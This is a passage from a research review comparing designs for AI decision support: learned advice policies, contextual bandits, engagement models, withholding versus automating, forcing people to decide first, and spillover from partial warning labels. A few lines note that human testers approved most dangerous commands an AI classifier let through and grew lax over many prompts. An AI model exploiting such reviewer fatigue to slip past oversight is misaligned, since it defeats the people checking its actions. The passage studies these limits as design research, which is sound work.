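The reward also left out the costs that make targeting attractive. It had no penalty for time or annoyance, so the software had no reason to use a slow or irritating step sparingly. A designer who wanted to learn a forcing policy could subtract a cost from the reward:

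r = (1 − λ)p + λd − k

Here k is the penalty for the step the person had to complete. If k is 0.05 for deciding first and 0 for plain advice, and only immediate accuracy matters, the software will make the person decide first when this improves accuracy by more than five percentage points. The designer still has to decide how much accuracy a minute of a clinician's time is worth. Buçinca and colleagues argue that users should set such objectives themselves, because a manager who controls λ could favour today's output over the staff's skills.

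The work has since appeared in *ACM Transactions on Computer-Human Interaction*, according to an announcement from Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school. The announcement describes the same two experiments and claims that reinforcement learning improved performance "more than any other type of AI support that's used today". This is an overstatement, since neither experiment included the decide-first or wait designs. The announcement also says the system takes into account how confident the AI is, but the system in the 2024 manuscript used whether the AI was actually correct.

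### Learning about each user with a contextual bandit

A policy trained on earlier participants may not suit a new user whose strengths are different. Bhatt, Chen and colleagues therefore built Modiste, a tool that starts with no information about the user and learns during the session (*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, 2023). It uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that chooses an action for each case, observes the result and uses it to improve later choices.

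A contextual bandit does not consider how an action will affect later cases, so the accuracy policy of Buçinca and colleagues made much the same kind of choice. The main difference is that Modiste learns online, from one person at a time. For each question, it repeats four steps:

1. It estimates how likely the person is to answer wrongly with each kind of help.
2. It usually chooses the help with the lowest estimated error, but sometimes tries another.
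3. The person answers, and the software checks whether the answer is right.
4. The software adds the result to its records and updates its estimates.

The more successful version estimates the person's error rate from similar past questions. In the user study, it used the eight most similar questions the person had already answered. Suppose the person saw the AI's answer on five of them and got one wrong, and answered the other three alone and got two wrong. The estimated error rate is 20% with the AI and 67% without, so Modiste shows the AI's answer. Its first 25 choices were random, and after that it chose at random 10% of the time to keep learning.

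The other version, called LinUCB, assumes that the chance of error changes linearly with the features of the question. It subtracts a bonus from the estimated error of each kind of help:

score = θ·x − α√(xᵀA⁻¹x)

The vector x describes the question, θ holds the weights learned so far for that kind of help, and the matrix A summarises the questions on which the person has received it. The square root is large when those questions were few or very different from the current one. Modiste picks the kind of help with the lowest score, so it favours help that seems to work or that it has not yet tried on similar questions. The parameter α sets how strongly it favours untried help.

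### How well it worked for real users

Bhatt and colleagues tested Modiste on 80 people. Thirty of them identified animals in 100 pictures, most of which the researchers had blurred. They either worked alone, saw an AI's label, or saw how a group of other people had labelled the picture. The researchers designed the task so that the AI was reliable for deer and cats and the group's labels were useful for horses and frogs.

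The version based on similar questions led to significantly fewer errors than any fixed kind of help, and fewer than a policy based on the majority preference of ten earlier users. However, each condition had only five people, and the researchers counted only the last ten pictures, so each condition's result is based on 50 decisions. They also built the task to reward switching between kinds of help.

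The other 50 people answered 60 multiple-choice questions, either alone or with an answer from an older OpenAI language model. The model correctly answered 87% to 91% of the questions on biology, computer science and foreign policy, but only 29% of the elementary mathematics questions, because the researchers had deliberately lowered its accuracy there.

In this more natural task, people with Modiste did better than people who worked alone, but no better on average than people who always saw the model's answer. Most participants benefited from seeing the answer, so a personal policy had little to improve. Modiste did learn to hide the model's answers to mathematics questions from many of the people who were good at the subject. Results also varied less between people than under the fixed policies.

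Modiste may be least helpful to the people who overrely on AI the most. In the second task, people who were worse at telling when to follow the model tended to make more errors under their learned policy. But only ten people used each version of the algorithm, and the correlation wasn't strong enough to rule out chance for either version.

The method also needs many decisions from each user. In simulations with five kinds of help for the picture task, the error rate under the better version fell from 19% after 50 decisions to 14% after 100 and 11% after 250. That might be acceptable for a radiologist who reads hundreds of scans a week, but a doctor who sees a rare disease twice a year would never give the software enough similar cases.

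While its early choices are random, the software may also give people help that makes their decisions worse, which is harder to justify when those decisions are about patients than when they are about pictures of animals. The software also needs prompt feedback on whether each answer was right, and Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that their method would need to be extended for tasks where feedback comes late.

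### The assumption that users stay the same

Modiste assumes that a person's chance of error on a given question, with a given kind of help, stays the same throughout a session. Experiments by Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that changes in trust challenge this assumption. If someone trusts the AI more after a run of right answers, records from the first ten minutes may no longer predict how they will respond to its advice.

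The user study itself shows a sign of this problem. Participants learned after each question whether they and the AI had been right. One expected the model to excel at mathematics but saw it struggle, so they stopped agreeing with it there while "heavily relying on it for everything else". Hiding the bad advice was less useful once this participant had learned to ignore it, but the software would still be counting their earlier mistakes.

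A designer could give recent decisions more weight, but the software would then have even less data to work with. The designer could also include the user's changing condition in the state. Buçinca and colleagues did this for skill by tracking accuracy so far, but none of their five variables tracked trust or fatigue.

Modiste chose between kinds of information and had no forcing step. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that software could hide the AI's answer behind a click instead of blocking access entirely. The same algorithm could choose between plain advice and a decide-first step for each user, but the effect of forcing would also need to stay fairly stable. That seems doubtful if people get used to the step and start entering careless first answers.

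### Planning around a user's hidden engagement

Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, start from how the user changes. They consider an assistant that gives too much advice, such as a car that warns of a collision every time the driver parks in their own garage. The driver may learn to ignore the warnings and then miss one that matters. The assistant should therefore consider how advice now will affect the user's attention later.

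Their model has a variable called engagement, θ, which is the chance that the user follows the AI's advice. The software cannot observe it directly. It sees only whether the task is familiar and whether the user decided correctly, and it has to infer engagement from these. The technical name for such a problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Engagement changes after each decision as follows, where η is the speed of change:

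| What happens | New level of engagement |
|---|---|
| AI advises, but the user would have been right anyway | θ(1 − η) |
| User follows the advice and avoids a mistake | θ + (1 − θ)η |
| User ignores the advice and makes a mistake | θ + (1 − θ)η |
| AI stays silent and the user is right | θ |
| AI stays silent and the user makes a mistake | θ + (1 − θ)η |

Suppose engagement is 0.80 and η is 0.3. One piece of unnecessary advice lowers engagement to 0.56, while one useful piece raises it to 0.86. If the AI advises on 20 easy tasks in a row, engagement falls almost to zero, and the user will ignore the advice on the first hard task.

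The software keeps a probability for each of 20 possible levels of engagement. Before each task, it simulates what could happen if it gave advice or withheld it, including how the user's engagement might change over several later tasks. It then chooses the action with the higher expected total reward. The discount factor was 0.95, so this policy gives considerable weight to future rewards, unlike the accuracy policy of Buçinca and colleagues.

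In one simulation, the tasks switched between familiar and unfamiliar every 20 steps. The simulated user was always right on familiar tasks and right 30% of the time on unfamiliar ones. The planned policy led to 91% correct decisions, compared with 85% when the AI always advised and 77% when it never did. Steyvers and Mayer then varied the assumptions one at a time:

| Simulated user | Planned advice | Constant advice | No advice |
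|---|---|---|---|
| Standard assumptions | 86.6% | 83.6% | 65.1% |
| Engagement changes slowly (η = 0.1) | 87.0% | 80.9% | 65.1% |
| Right on only 80% of familiar tasks | 78.2% | 78.2% | 55.1% |

Planning helped most when engagement took a long time to recover. It gave no benefit when users needed some help even with familiar tasks, because the best policy was then to advise every time.

Under most assumptions, the planned policy gave advice about half the time, which was also how often tasks were unfamiliar. It may therefore have done little more than advise only on unfamiliar tasks. The simulations did not compare the policy with that simpler rule, so they don't show how much the planning improved on it.

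Steyvers and Mayer leave testing the model on people to future work. Its rules for how engagement changes are assumptions. They also assume that users can tell what they would have decided without the advice, which may often be false. Someone who sees a diagnosis may feel that they would have thought of it anyway.

The same approach could apply to forcing, with the hidden variable being how carefully the user completes the step. Each unnecessary step would make the user less careful, much as Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands after they had seen many prompts. Researchers could estimate how fast this happens by randomly varying how many unnecessary steps people face and then measuring how they handle the next useful one.

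The model would also need an AI that makes mistakes. In the current version, the AI's advice is always right, so a fully engaged user follows every suggestion and never makes an error. If the AI were fallible, the same user would also follow every wrong suggestion, so the software would have to encourage users to pay attention to the advice without encouraging them to simply follow it.

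## The view that withholding advice or automating works better than forcing

If software can identify which of an AI's diagnoses are doubtful, it could hide them and let the clinician decide alone. It could also act on the confident ones without human review. On this view, systems don't need to show people doubtful advice and then make them think harder about it.

The earlier worked example, in which a trigger flags 300 of 1,000 cases and catches 140 of the AI's 200 errors, allows a first comparison. With plain advice, people accept 60% of wrong outputs and reject 10% of right ones. With forcing, they accept 40% and reject 15%. The table shows how many decisions are right under each approach:

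| Approach | 300 flagged cases | 700 unflagged cases |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 200 | 600 |
| Forcing | 220 | 580 |
| Withholding, if people alone are right 70% of the time | 210 | 490 |
| Withholding, if people alone are right 80% of the time | 240 | 560 |
| Automating | 160 | 640 |

For the flagged cases, withholding advice works better than forcing if people are right more than 73% of the time on their own. For the unflagged cases, automation works best. With plain advice, people reject 64 right outputs among these cases and catch only 24 errors, so automating them adds 40 right decisions, twice the gain from forcing the flagged cases.

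Only automation spares people the effort of thinking, though. A clinician who gets no advice still has to reach a diagnosis alone, just as in the first half of a decide-first design.

### Learning when to show advice

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) tested whether software can learn when its advice will help. Participants read short descriptions of US defendants awaiting trial and estimated each one's chance of missing a court date or being arrested again before the trial. An algorithm made the same prediction, similar to the risk scores American judges see when deciding whom to release.

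A second model decided whether to show the person the algorithm's prediction, using that prediction, the person's own prediction and the defendant's description. The researchers trained it on 6,250 predictions that 250 people had made without help in an earlier experiment. They labelled an example "advise" if the algorithm had come closer than the person to what the defendant went on to do, which happened a third of the time. They also added simulated predictions and slightly altered copies of the defendants' descriptions to the training data.

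The rule needs the person's prediction, so everyone had to answer first. If the software then showed the advice, the person could revise their prediction. Otherwise, the first prediction became final.

The 1,096 participants each judged 50 defendants under one of five conditions. The linear score is one minus the error, and the quadratic score is one minus the squared error. Someone who puts the risk at 40% for a defendant who then misses court has an error of 0.6, so the scores are 0.4 and 0.64. The last column shows how often people adopted the advice exactly when it differed from their own prediction:

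| When the software showed advice | Linear score | Quadratic score | Advice adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.560 | 0.719 | – |
| Always | 0.578 | 0.770 | 31% |
| At random | 0.578 | 0.755 | 68% |
| When the learned rule chose | 0.622 | 0.781 | 74% |
| Only when the algorithm was closer to the truth | 0.653 | 0.825 | 72% |

The "always" condition is uniform forcing with a decide-first design, and the learned rule did significantly better than this condition on both scores. The learned rule also did better than showing advice at random, although the random group saw advice on about 25% of predictions, compared with 37% for the learned-rule group. The last condition required knowing the outcome, so it is only an upper limit.

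Showing advice can do harm even after people have formed their own view. Noti and Chen reanalysed an experiment in which people made a prediction before seeing the algorithm's, and found that these first predictions were closer to the truth than the algorithm's 36% of the time. In about a third of those cases, seeing the algorithm's prediction made the person's final one worse. Constant advice also led people to imitate the algorithm. It never predicted zero risk, and participants who always saw its predictions almost stopped predicting zero risk too, although people's zero-risk predictions were more accurate than their predictions on average.

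The result has two weaknesses as an argument for withholding advice. First, when the learned rule showed advice, people also saw a warning that their current prediction was probably far off. The "always" group got no such warning, so some of the improvement may come from the warning rather than from withholding advice. Second, the mix of errors changed. If a prediction above 30% counts as high risk, the learned rule reduced the share of defendants rated high risk among those who did not violate their release terms from 38% to 23%, compared with constant advice. But it raised the share rated low risk among those who did violate them from 42% to 51%. A court that worries most about missed risks might prefer constant advice.

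The experiment required people to give their own answer for every decision before advice was shown or withheld. The results suggest that some advice should stay hidden after people have answered, but they do not show that withholding advice can replace requiring people to answer first.

### Estimating who is more likely to be right

*Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) compared targeted forcing and withholding more directly. It argues that an AI's confidence alone is a poor guide to whether someone should doubt the AI. If the AI has a 60% chance of being right and the person 50%, encouraging the person to trust their own judgement makes the result worse.

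Participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from their age, education, occupation, marital status and working hours. The software estimated each participant's chance of being right in four steps:

1. The participant judged 20 people without help.
2. The software fitted a decision tree to these answers and turned it into a set of if-then rules, such as predicting a high income for a married manager.
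3. The participant corrected any rules that did not match their reasoning.
4. For each new case, the software found the ten most similar cases with known incomes and used the rules to predict what the participant would have said about them.

The estimate gives more weight to closer matches:

chance of being right = average of [w × (1 if the rules are right, 0 if not) + (1 − w) × 0.5]

Here w is 2/(2 + d), and d is the distance between the new case and the old one. An identical case has a weight of 1, and a very different one has a weight near 0, so it contributes about 0.5 whether the rules were right or wrong. Suppose all ten cases are at a distance of 2, so w is 0.5, and the rules are right on eight of them. Each success then contributes 0.75 and each failure 0.25, so the average is 0.65. If the AI's confidence is 60%, the software rates the participant as more likely to be right than the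 AI.

In a check with 30 people, the rules correctly predicted 81% of their later answers. When only the person or only the AI was right, the method picked the right one 76% of the time, compared with 67% for a simple cutoff on the AI's confidence. The method still picked the wrong one in about a quarter of these cases.

### Changing the order or hiding the recommendation

Ma and colleagues then tried three ways of using the estimates. In the first, the software displayed both chances of being right next to the AI's recommendation.

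In the second way, participants had to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation when they seemed more likely than the AI to be right. Otherwise, they saw it immediately. This is targeted forcing with a decide-first design, but its trigger compares the person with the AI, unlike the triggers described earlier.

The third way was to withhold the AI's recommendation when the participant seemed more likely to be right, and to show only an explanation of which attributes had influenced the AI.

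The AI was right on 70% of the test cases. The analysis covered 289 people, with 56 to 59 in each condition:

| Condition | Accuracy | Compared with showing the AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% | – |
| AI's confidence shown | 72.0% | – |
| Both estimates shown | 75.8% | Not significant (p = 0.078) |
| Targeted forcing | 76.7% | Significantly better (p = 0.027) |
| Recommendation withheld | 75.4% | Not significant (p = 0.078) |

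The 1.3-point gap between forcing and withholding could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. The results for specific kinds of cases are more informative. When the participant seemed more likely to be right but the AI was also right, targeted forcing led to significantly higher accuracy than withholding the recommendation. When the AI was unsure and wrong, withholding did significantly better than showing the AI's confidence. Forcing also did better than showing confidence in those cases, but not significantly.

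Withholding also seems to have affected the cases where people did see the recommendation. People in the withholding group agreed with the AI least often of the three groups when it was the more likely to be right, and the researchers suspect that they had got used to working without it. Participants found the system with targeted forcing significantly more complex than one that showed only the AI's confidence, but their satisfaction and wish to use the system in future did not differ significantly.

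The comparison with the person's own ability may also help when the AI is confident but wrong. When the AI was wrong despite confidence above 70%, people with targeted forcing did significantly better than those who saw only its confidence. A trigger based only on uncertainty would usually miss these errors, but this one can fire whenever the person seems more reliable than the AI.

The experiment had no group that always decided before seeing the advice and no group that did so at random. It therefore shows that targeted forcing improved on a common way of presenting advice, but not that the trigger caused the improvement. The estimate also requires 20 unaided decisions and some rule-editing before it is useful, and such rules would be hard to write for a photograph of a rash.

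### Automating the confident cases

The strongest evidence for automation comes from a fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; latest version August 2026). The paper examines how best to divide such work between people and an AI. The number of possible policies is enormous because a designer could automate any set of cases and reveal any amount of the AI's prediction.

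Their shortcut is a sufficient statistic, which in economics means a quantity that summarises everything about people's behaviour needed to answer a particular question. Here it is a curve, V(x), which gives the chance that a person labels a statement correctly after seeing the AI's probability x that the statement is true. A designer who knows the curve does not need to know whether people's mistakes come from laziness, distrust or bad reasoning.

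If the software labels the statement itself, it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The best achievable accuracy for a given prediction is therefore:

W(x) = the largest of V(x), x and 1 − x

The software should automate when V(x) is below the larger of x and 1 − x, that is, when people would do worse than the AI's own best guess. The researchers' first experiment gave these estimates:

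| AI's probability that a statement is true | Accuracy if automated | Accuracy of people who see it |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

The method assumes that people respond only to the probability they see, whatever policy produced it. It also requires the AI's probabilities to be calibrated. If the curve bends upwards, as it did here, showing people the exact prediction is better than showing them a vaguer one.

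### What the fact-checking experiment found

In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, with predictions from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They could search the web, but the AI could not. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI's 73.3%. People did better than the AI when it was unsure, but worse when the probability it gave was below 33% or above 69%.

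People also made less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on statements it rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%. The researchers estimate that this lost effort did little damage, which weakens the case for forcing thought on confident outputs. Showing the predictions lowered the accuracy of people's own judgement, before they took the AI's view into account, by only 0.1 percentage points overall, though by 2.7 points for statements the AI considered very likely to be false.

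The larger problem was overconfidence. Twenty-nine percent of the statements people called definitely false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting people's excessive faith in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, whereas correcting the weight they gave the AI would add only 0.1. Making overconfident people commit to an answer first might restore some effort, but it could also make them cling more firmly to a wrong answer. The problem may differ among experts, since earlier work found that radiologists gave too little weight to the AI but did not overrate themselves.

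In the second stage, new participants worked under five policies. The table includes the main ones, along with full automation. Time is the average per statement and counts automated statements as zero:

| Policy | Accuracy | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| People decide without a prediction | 68.9% | 48 s |
| People always see the prediction | 72.3% | 45 s |
| Automate confident cases, show the prediction on the rest | 74.9% | 20 s |
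| Automate confident cases, withhold the prediction on the rest | 74.7% | 16 s |
| Automate everything | 73.3% | 0 s |

Automating the confident cases and showing people the prediction on the rest was significantly more accurate than showing people every prediction or automating everything. It also cut the time people spent by more than half. On the uncertain cases, showing the prediction made no significant difference, presumably because people learn very little from a probability near 50%.

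That counts against forcing based on the AI's uncertainty, because if people ignore or gain little from uncertain predictions, making them think before they see one should not change much. However, these participants saw a probability rather than a firm recommendation. A clinician who sees only the word "eczema" may be more easily misled than one who sees that the AI gives it a 57% chance.

Every participant who received a prediction saw it before answering, so the experiment did not directly test forcing. Researchers could test it by measuring a second accuracy curve, for people who answer before seeing the prediction. Forcing would be the most accurate choice wherever that curve was above both V(x) and the accuracy of automation. In the middle row of the earlier estimates, for example, forced answers would have to be right more than 64% of the time.

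Better AI strengthens the case for automation. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, and gave it web access. The model alone was right on 86.4% of statements. They estimate that people who always see its predictions would be right on 83.0%, and that the best mixture of people and automation would reach 86.7%. In that mixture, people would still judge 14% of statements but would raise accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points over the model alone. These estimates are based on how people responded to the older model in 2024, and the researchers have not tested them with new participants.

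### When forcing beats withholding

People first answer on their own in a decide-first design, as they do when advice is withheld, but then they see the advice. This kind of forcing therefore leads to more right decisions than withholding if seeing the advice changes more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

Let h be the chance that the first answer is right and p the chance that the AI is wrong. Let g be the chance that someone with a wrong answer adopts right advice, and m the chance that someone with a right answer adopts wrong advice. If the person's errors and the AI's are unrelated, forcing is more accurate when

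(1 − p)(1 − h)g > p·h·m

or, solved for p:

p < (1 − h)g / ((1 − h)g + h·m)

The study of 46 physicians described at the start gives rough values. The physicians were right 70.8% of the time unaided. When the advice came without a citation, 34% of physicians with an incorrect answer adopted correct advice, and 8% of those with a correct answer adopted incorrect advice. At those rates, forcing would beat withholding as long as the AI was wrong in fewer than 64% of the flagged cases. With a citation, the two rates were 77% and 65%, and the limit falls to 33%.

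The worked example's trigger has a precision of 47%, which lies between the two limits. With these rates, a designer should withhold advice that comes with a citation and force a first answer before showing advice that doesn't. But the physicians' rates cover all kinds of cases, and people may respond differently on the hard cases that a trigger tends to flag.

The formula also explains why withholding worked so well in experiments where the software hid the AI's advice only when it was wrong. There, p is 1 for every hidden output, so withholding loses no good advice. With a real trigger, more than half of the hidden outputs may be right. Withholding is then attractive mainly when people are already good at the task or are very easily misled. Forcing suits cases where people often need the advice and can judge it reasonably well once they have their own answer.

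### Seeing and contesting the advice

Apart from accuracy, another reason to show people what the AI recommends is that they can then question it. If a judge never sees a risk score, neither the judge nor the defendant can challenge it. Hiding the score keeps it from influencing the decision, but a defendant whose low score would have supported release loses that support without knowing it.

In their ethics statement, Noti and Chen note that removing people from decisions can make it hard to hold anyone accountable. They left the final prediction to a person and asked for an independent opinion first, but did not address transparency in the choice of when to advise. A decide-first design has an advantage here because it can record the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the final decision. A hospital investigating a mistake could then see whether the advice had caused it.

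Some rules withhold advice for reasons unrelated to its quality. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) describes an algorithm that offers advice only if the person is at least 50% likely to accept it. It also counts the effort of dealing with a disagreement against giving advice. This avoids pointless interruptions, but a doctor who usually dismisses warnings about a rare disease might never see a correct one. Forcing would at least show the doctor that warning.

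Automation is not an option where people must make the final decision for legal or ethical reasons. Agarwal and colleagues recognise that society may want people to make the final decision even in fact-checking. Their best policy without automation was to show the AI's prediction every time, and withholding it every time lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

### The human check on confident errors

Automation also lets through any errors that people would have caught. With GPT-4o, the best policy left about 45% of statements to people. If people were right on roughly 64% of those, about 15% of the automated labels must have been wrong, and no one would have reviewed them.

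Whether a human check is worth keeping depends on how many correct outputs people would reject. In the 700 unflagged cases of the worked example, people given plain advice catch 24 of the AI's 60 errors but reject 64 of its 640 correct outputs. If missing an error is as bad as rejecting a correct output, automation is better. If missing an error is more than about 2.7 times as harmful, the human check is worth keeping despite lowering overall accuracy.

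People may be much worse at catching these errors than the example assumes. Anthropic's testers stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that its classifier had let through. If clinicians caught 5% of the errors in the unflagged cases, a missed error would have to be about 21 times as harmful as a wrong rejection to justify keeping them involved.

Forcing might make the check stronger. With the effects assumed in the example, people forced to think about the unflagged cases would catch 36 of the 60 errors and reject 96 right outputs. Forcing and automation again break even when missing an error is about 2.7 times as bad as rejecting a right output. Below that ratio, automating these cases does best, and above it, forcing does better than automation or plain advice, provided people can spare the extra effort. In the earlier mole example, the ratio was ten, so this would mean forcing a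 decision even in unflagged cases.

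## The case for forcing every decision

If a missed cancer does enough harm, a skin clinic should make clinicians think harder even about cases the trigger has not flagged. It could do this by dropping the trigger and forcing every decision. Most researchers treat uniform forcing as the policy to improve on, so much of the argument for it has to come from studies they ran for other reasons.

### What a designer gains by dropping the trigger

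Uniform forcing is simpler to run than a trigger, which needs labelled cases to set its threshold, a new threshold when the AI's error rate changes, and retesting when a developer replaces the model. Uniform forcing also works with an AI system that gives no usable confidence score.

Forcing every decision also covers errors that no available signal predicts. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, half of all errors fell outside the least confident fifth of outputs, even with the best confidence measure. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), a paper on hidden risks in AI systems, adds that poor confidence estimates can be difficult to detect, so a designer may not know which errors the trigger misses. But a forcing step does not ensure that people catch an error. In the nutrition experiment, people still accepted 48% of the AI's wrong ingredients when they faced a forcing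 step on every question.

One argument for forcing every decision is equal treatment. Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), who favour selective friction, warn in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* that it may demand more effort from some groups than from others. If a trigger depends on expertise, and expertise differs between men and women, one sex will have to do more to see the same advice. Uniform forcing requires the same step of everyone, although people may still benefit unequally, as those with high and low Need for Cognition did.

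Forcing every decision also makes auditing easier, at least when people must answer before seeing the AI's advice. The hospital can then count across all cases how often the advice corrected a mistake and how often it introduced one. With targeted forcing, it has first answers only for flagged cases, which are not typical. An inspector can also check compliance with a uniform rule by confirming that the step appeared every time.

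Collins and colleagues also worry that heavy use of language models could damage people's ability to think critically. If so, clinicians who decide first only on flagged cases would lose practice on routine ones. Their experiment lasted about half an hour, which is too short to show whether this happens.

Despite these advantages, forcing the 700 unflagged cases in the worked example averts 12 more bad decisions but turns 32 good ones into bad ones if b, the rise in underreliance, is 5 points. These figures hold only if people handle unflagged cases the same way whether or not the software forces the flagged ones. The remaining argument for uniform forcing is that, when only some outputs are forced, people will take an unforced output to be safe and so handle it differently. They can't infer safety from a missing forcing step if every output has one.

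### Friction that spread to other topics

Collins and colleagues ran one of the few experiments in which software added friction to only some of a person's questions. They recruited 100 people in the United States to answer multiple-choice questions on four topics. Participants first answered five questions per topic without help. They then answered ten more per topic and could click a button to see an answer from an older OpenAI language model, so even the control group saw the model's answers only on demand. After each of these later questions, the software showed participants whether they had been right and, if they had looked at the model's answer, whether it had been right.

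In the friction group, anyone who beat the model's average score on a topic had to click a second button on every question in that topic to confirm that they wanted to see the prediction. The button showed both scores, such as 3 out of 10 for the AI and 4 out of 10 for the person. The researchers had deliberately weakened the model on foreign policy and computer science.

| Topic | Model's accuracy | People who faced the second button (of 53) | Accuracy, control group | Accuracy, friction group |
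|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign policy | 30% | 42 | 40% | 46% |
| Mathematics | 30% | 49 | 67% | 66% |
| Computer science | 60% | 12 | 55% | 58% |
| Biology | 90% | 0 | 67% | 67% |

The friction group looked at the model's answers significantly less often than the control group on all four topics, including biology, where nobody saw the second button. Accuracy did not change significantly on any topic.

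People consulted the model less on the biology questions, which had no friction, even though it could have helped them most there. Defenders of uniform forcing worry about the opposite. Accuracy in biology did not fall, but with groups of about 50 people the experiment could easily have missed a drop of five points.

This is still a problem for targeting, because a targeted step is meant to leave people's use of good advice unchanged. In the worked example, targeted forcing has a net gain of 20 decisions when b is 5 points. That gain would disappear if forcing 300 cases made people as wary on the other 700 as forcing those directly would. A quarter of that effect would reduce the gain to 15.

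The message on the second button may explain much of the change. It said that the model was worse than the user at one subject, and people may have concluded that the model was weak in general. After the test, the friction group estimated the model's accuracy in biology at 55% and their own at 48%, while the control group estimated 60% and 40%. Both differences between the groups are small enough to be due to chance. Simply asking people to decide first gives them no information about the AI's record, so the effect might not spread in the same way.

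Clicks are also an incomplete measure of reliance. The researchers recorded only final answers, so they could not tell whether a wrong answer had persuaded someone who looked at it. No group faced the second button on every question, so it is unclear whether that would have discouraged people even more from using the model's biology answers.

### Headlines without a warning

If people are forced to think harder about only some AI outputs, they may assume the rest are safe. The best support for this fear comes from research on false news. Fact-checkers can label only some false headlines, and in *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) suspected that readers would assume an unlabeled headline had been checked and found true.

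They used a mathematical model to show that a perfectly rational reader could make this inference. In a simple version, fact-checkers never make mistakes, t is the share of headlines that are true, and k is the share of headlines that they check. The chance that an unlabelled headline is true is then

t / (t + (1 − t)(1 − k))

If half of all headlines are true, and fact-checkers examine three-quarters of all headlines and label only the false ones, then the share of unlabeled headlines that are true is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.125), or 80%. A reader who sees no label should therefore raise their estimate that the headline is true from 50% to 80%.

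In the first experiment, 5,271 people rated 24 headlines, half of them false. For one group, six of the 12 false headlines were tagged as disputed by fact-checkers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the average perceived accuracy of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187, while the average for untagged false headlines rose to 0.229. The rise was statistically significant but tiny, perhaps because many people did not notice the tags.

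In the second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. One group saw a red "FALSE" stamp on 12 of 16 false headlines. Another group saw those stamps plus a "TRUE" stamp on 12 of 16 true headlines.

| Share of headlines people would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
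| False, not stamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, not stamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

People who saw only "FALSE" stamps became more willing to share false headlines without a stamp, and 38% of them said afterwards that they believed fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines. In the group that also saw "TRUE" stamps, only 16% believed this, and people became slightly less willing to share unstamped false headlines.

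Trusting the unstamped headlines more was reasonable in this experiment. In the group with "FALSE" stamps only, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true, compared with half of all headlines. But the same reasoning led people to trust the other four more, even though they were false.

In both experiments, the rise for unlabelled headlines was roughly a third as large as the fall for labelled ones. Pennycook and colleagues calculate that if fact-checkers label fewer than about a third of false headlines, the labels will increase belief in false news overall. The threshold is 32% using the table's sharing rates for false headlines, and would be 25% if the rise were exactly a third of the fall. The trigger in the worked example catches 70% of the AI's errors, so a spillover of this relative size would not outweigh the trigger's direct effect on wrong outputs.

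### Do the results replicate?

Experiments on labels for AI-generated images have mostly found a similar effect. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed Instagram-style posts to people in Germany. Labelling some images made the unlabelled ones seem slightly more authentic, an effect about one-fifth the size of a label's direct effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which reports two survey experiments with 11,044 people, also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

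*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) studied images that accompany misinformation. According to a summary by CISPA, a German information security research centre, labels made people more likely to trust false content without a label and to doubt true content with one.

Research on news headlines is less supportive of forcing every decision. Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2019), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, report that tagging some headlines "Disputed" or "Rated false" did not affect belief in untagged headlines, whether true or false, but a general warning about false news made people believe true headlines less. This resembles the main drawback of uniform forcing, which is that it also makes people cautious about good information.

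Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found no significant effect on unlabelled headlines in either of two experiments. In the second, ratings of unlabelled headlines rose by 0.04 points on a six-point scale, with a margin of error from −0.04 to 0.11. The label lowered ratings of the headlines that carried it by 0.11 points. The estimated spillover was about a third of the direct effect, as in the work of Pennycook and colleagues, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. This null result is therefore weak evidence against an implied truth effect, also because the label marked headlines as AI-generated rather than false.

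The experiments suggest that putting warnings on some items can increase belief in the items without warnings, but usually by much less than it reduces belief in the items with them. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) cites research on the "tainted truth effect", in which mistaken warnings reduce trust in accurate content. A forcing step on a correct diagnosis might similarly reduce trust in that diagnosis.

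### How far headlines resemble AI advice

Fact-checkers and triggers both examine a stream of claims, flag some of the false ones and miss others, so the user has to decide what the lack of a flag means.

The effect is more likely with AI advice because a trigger usually scores every output, so an output without a forcing step has passed some kind of test. An unlabelled headline may just be unchecked, and "TRUE" stamps helped by removing that ambiguity. A designer cannot remove the implication of safety by marking the outputs that passed, because every output shown without a step has passed.

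Other differences make the effect less likely. Users who are asked to answer first aren't told that the AI is wrong, whereas readers who see a "FALSE" stamp are told that the headline is. Many users may never realize that a trigger chose the case. Headlines also come from many sources, so readers learn little about the reliability of the next one from a stamp on one. AI advice comes from a single system, so doubt about one answer may spread to all of them.

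That last difference could explain why Collins and colleagues found the opposite of an implied truth effect. A forcing step can suggest that this case is riskier than the others, which makes people trust the AI more on unforced cases. It can also suggest that the AI makes mistakes in general, which makes people warier on those cases. The second button in their study described the AI's poor record, which probably made this general warning unusually strong.

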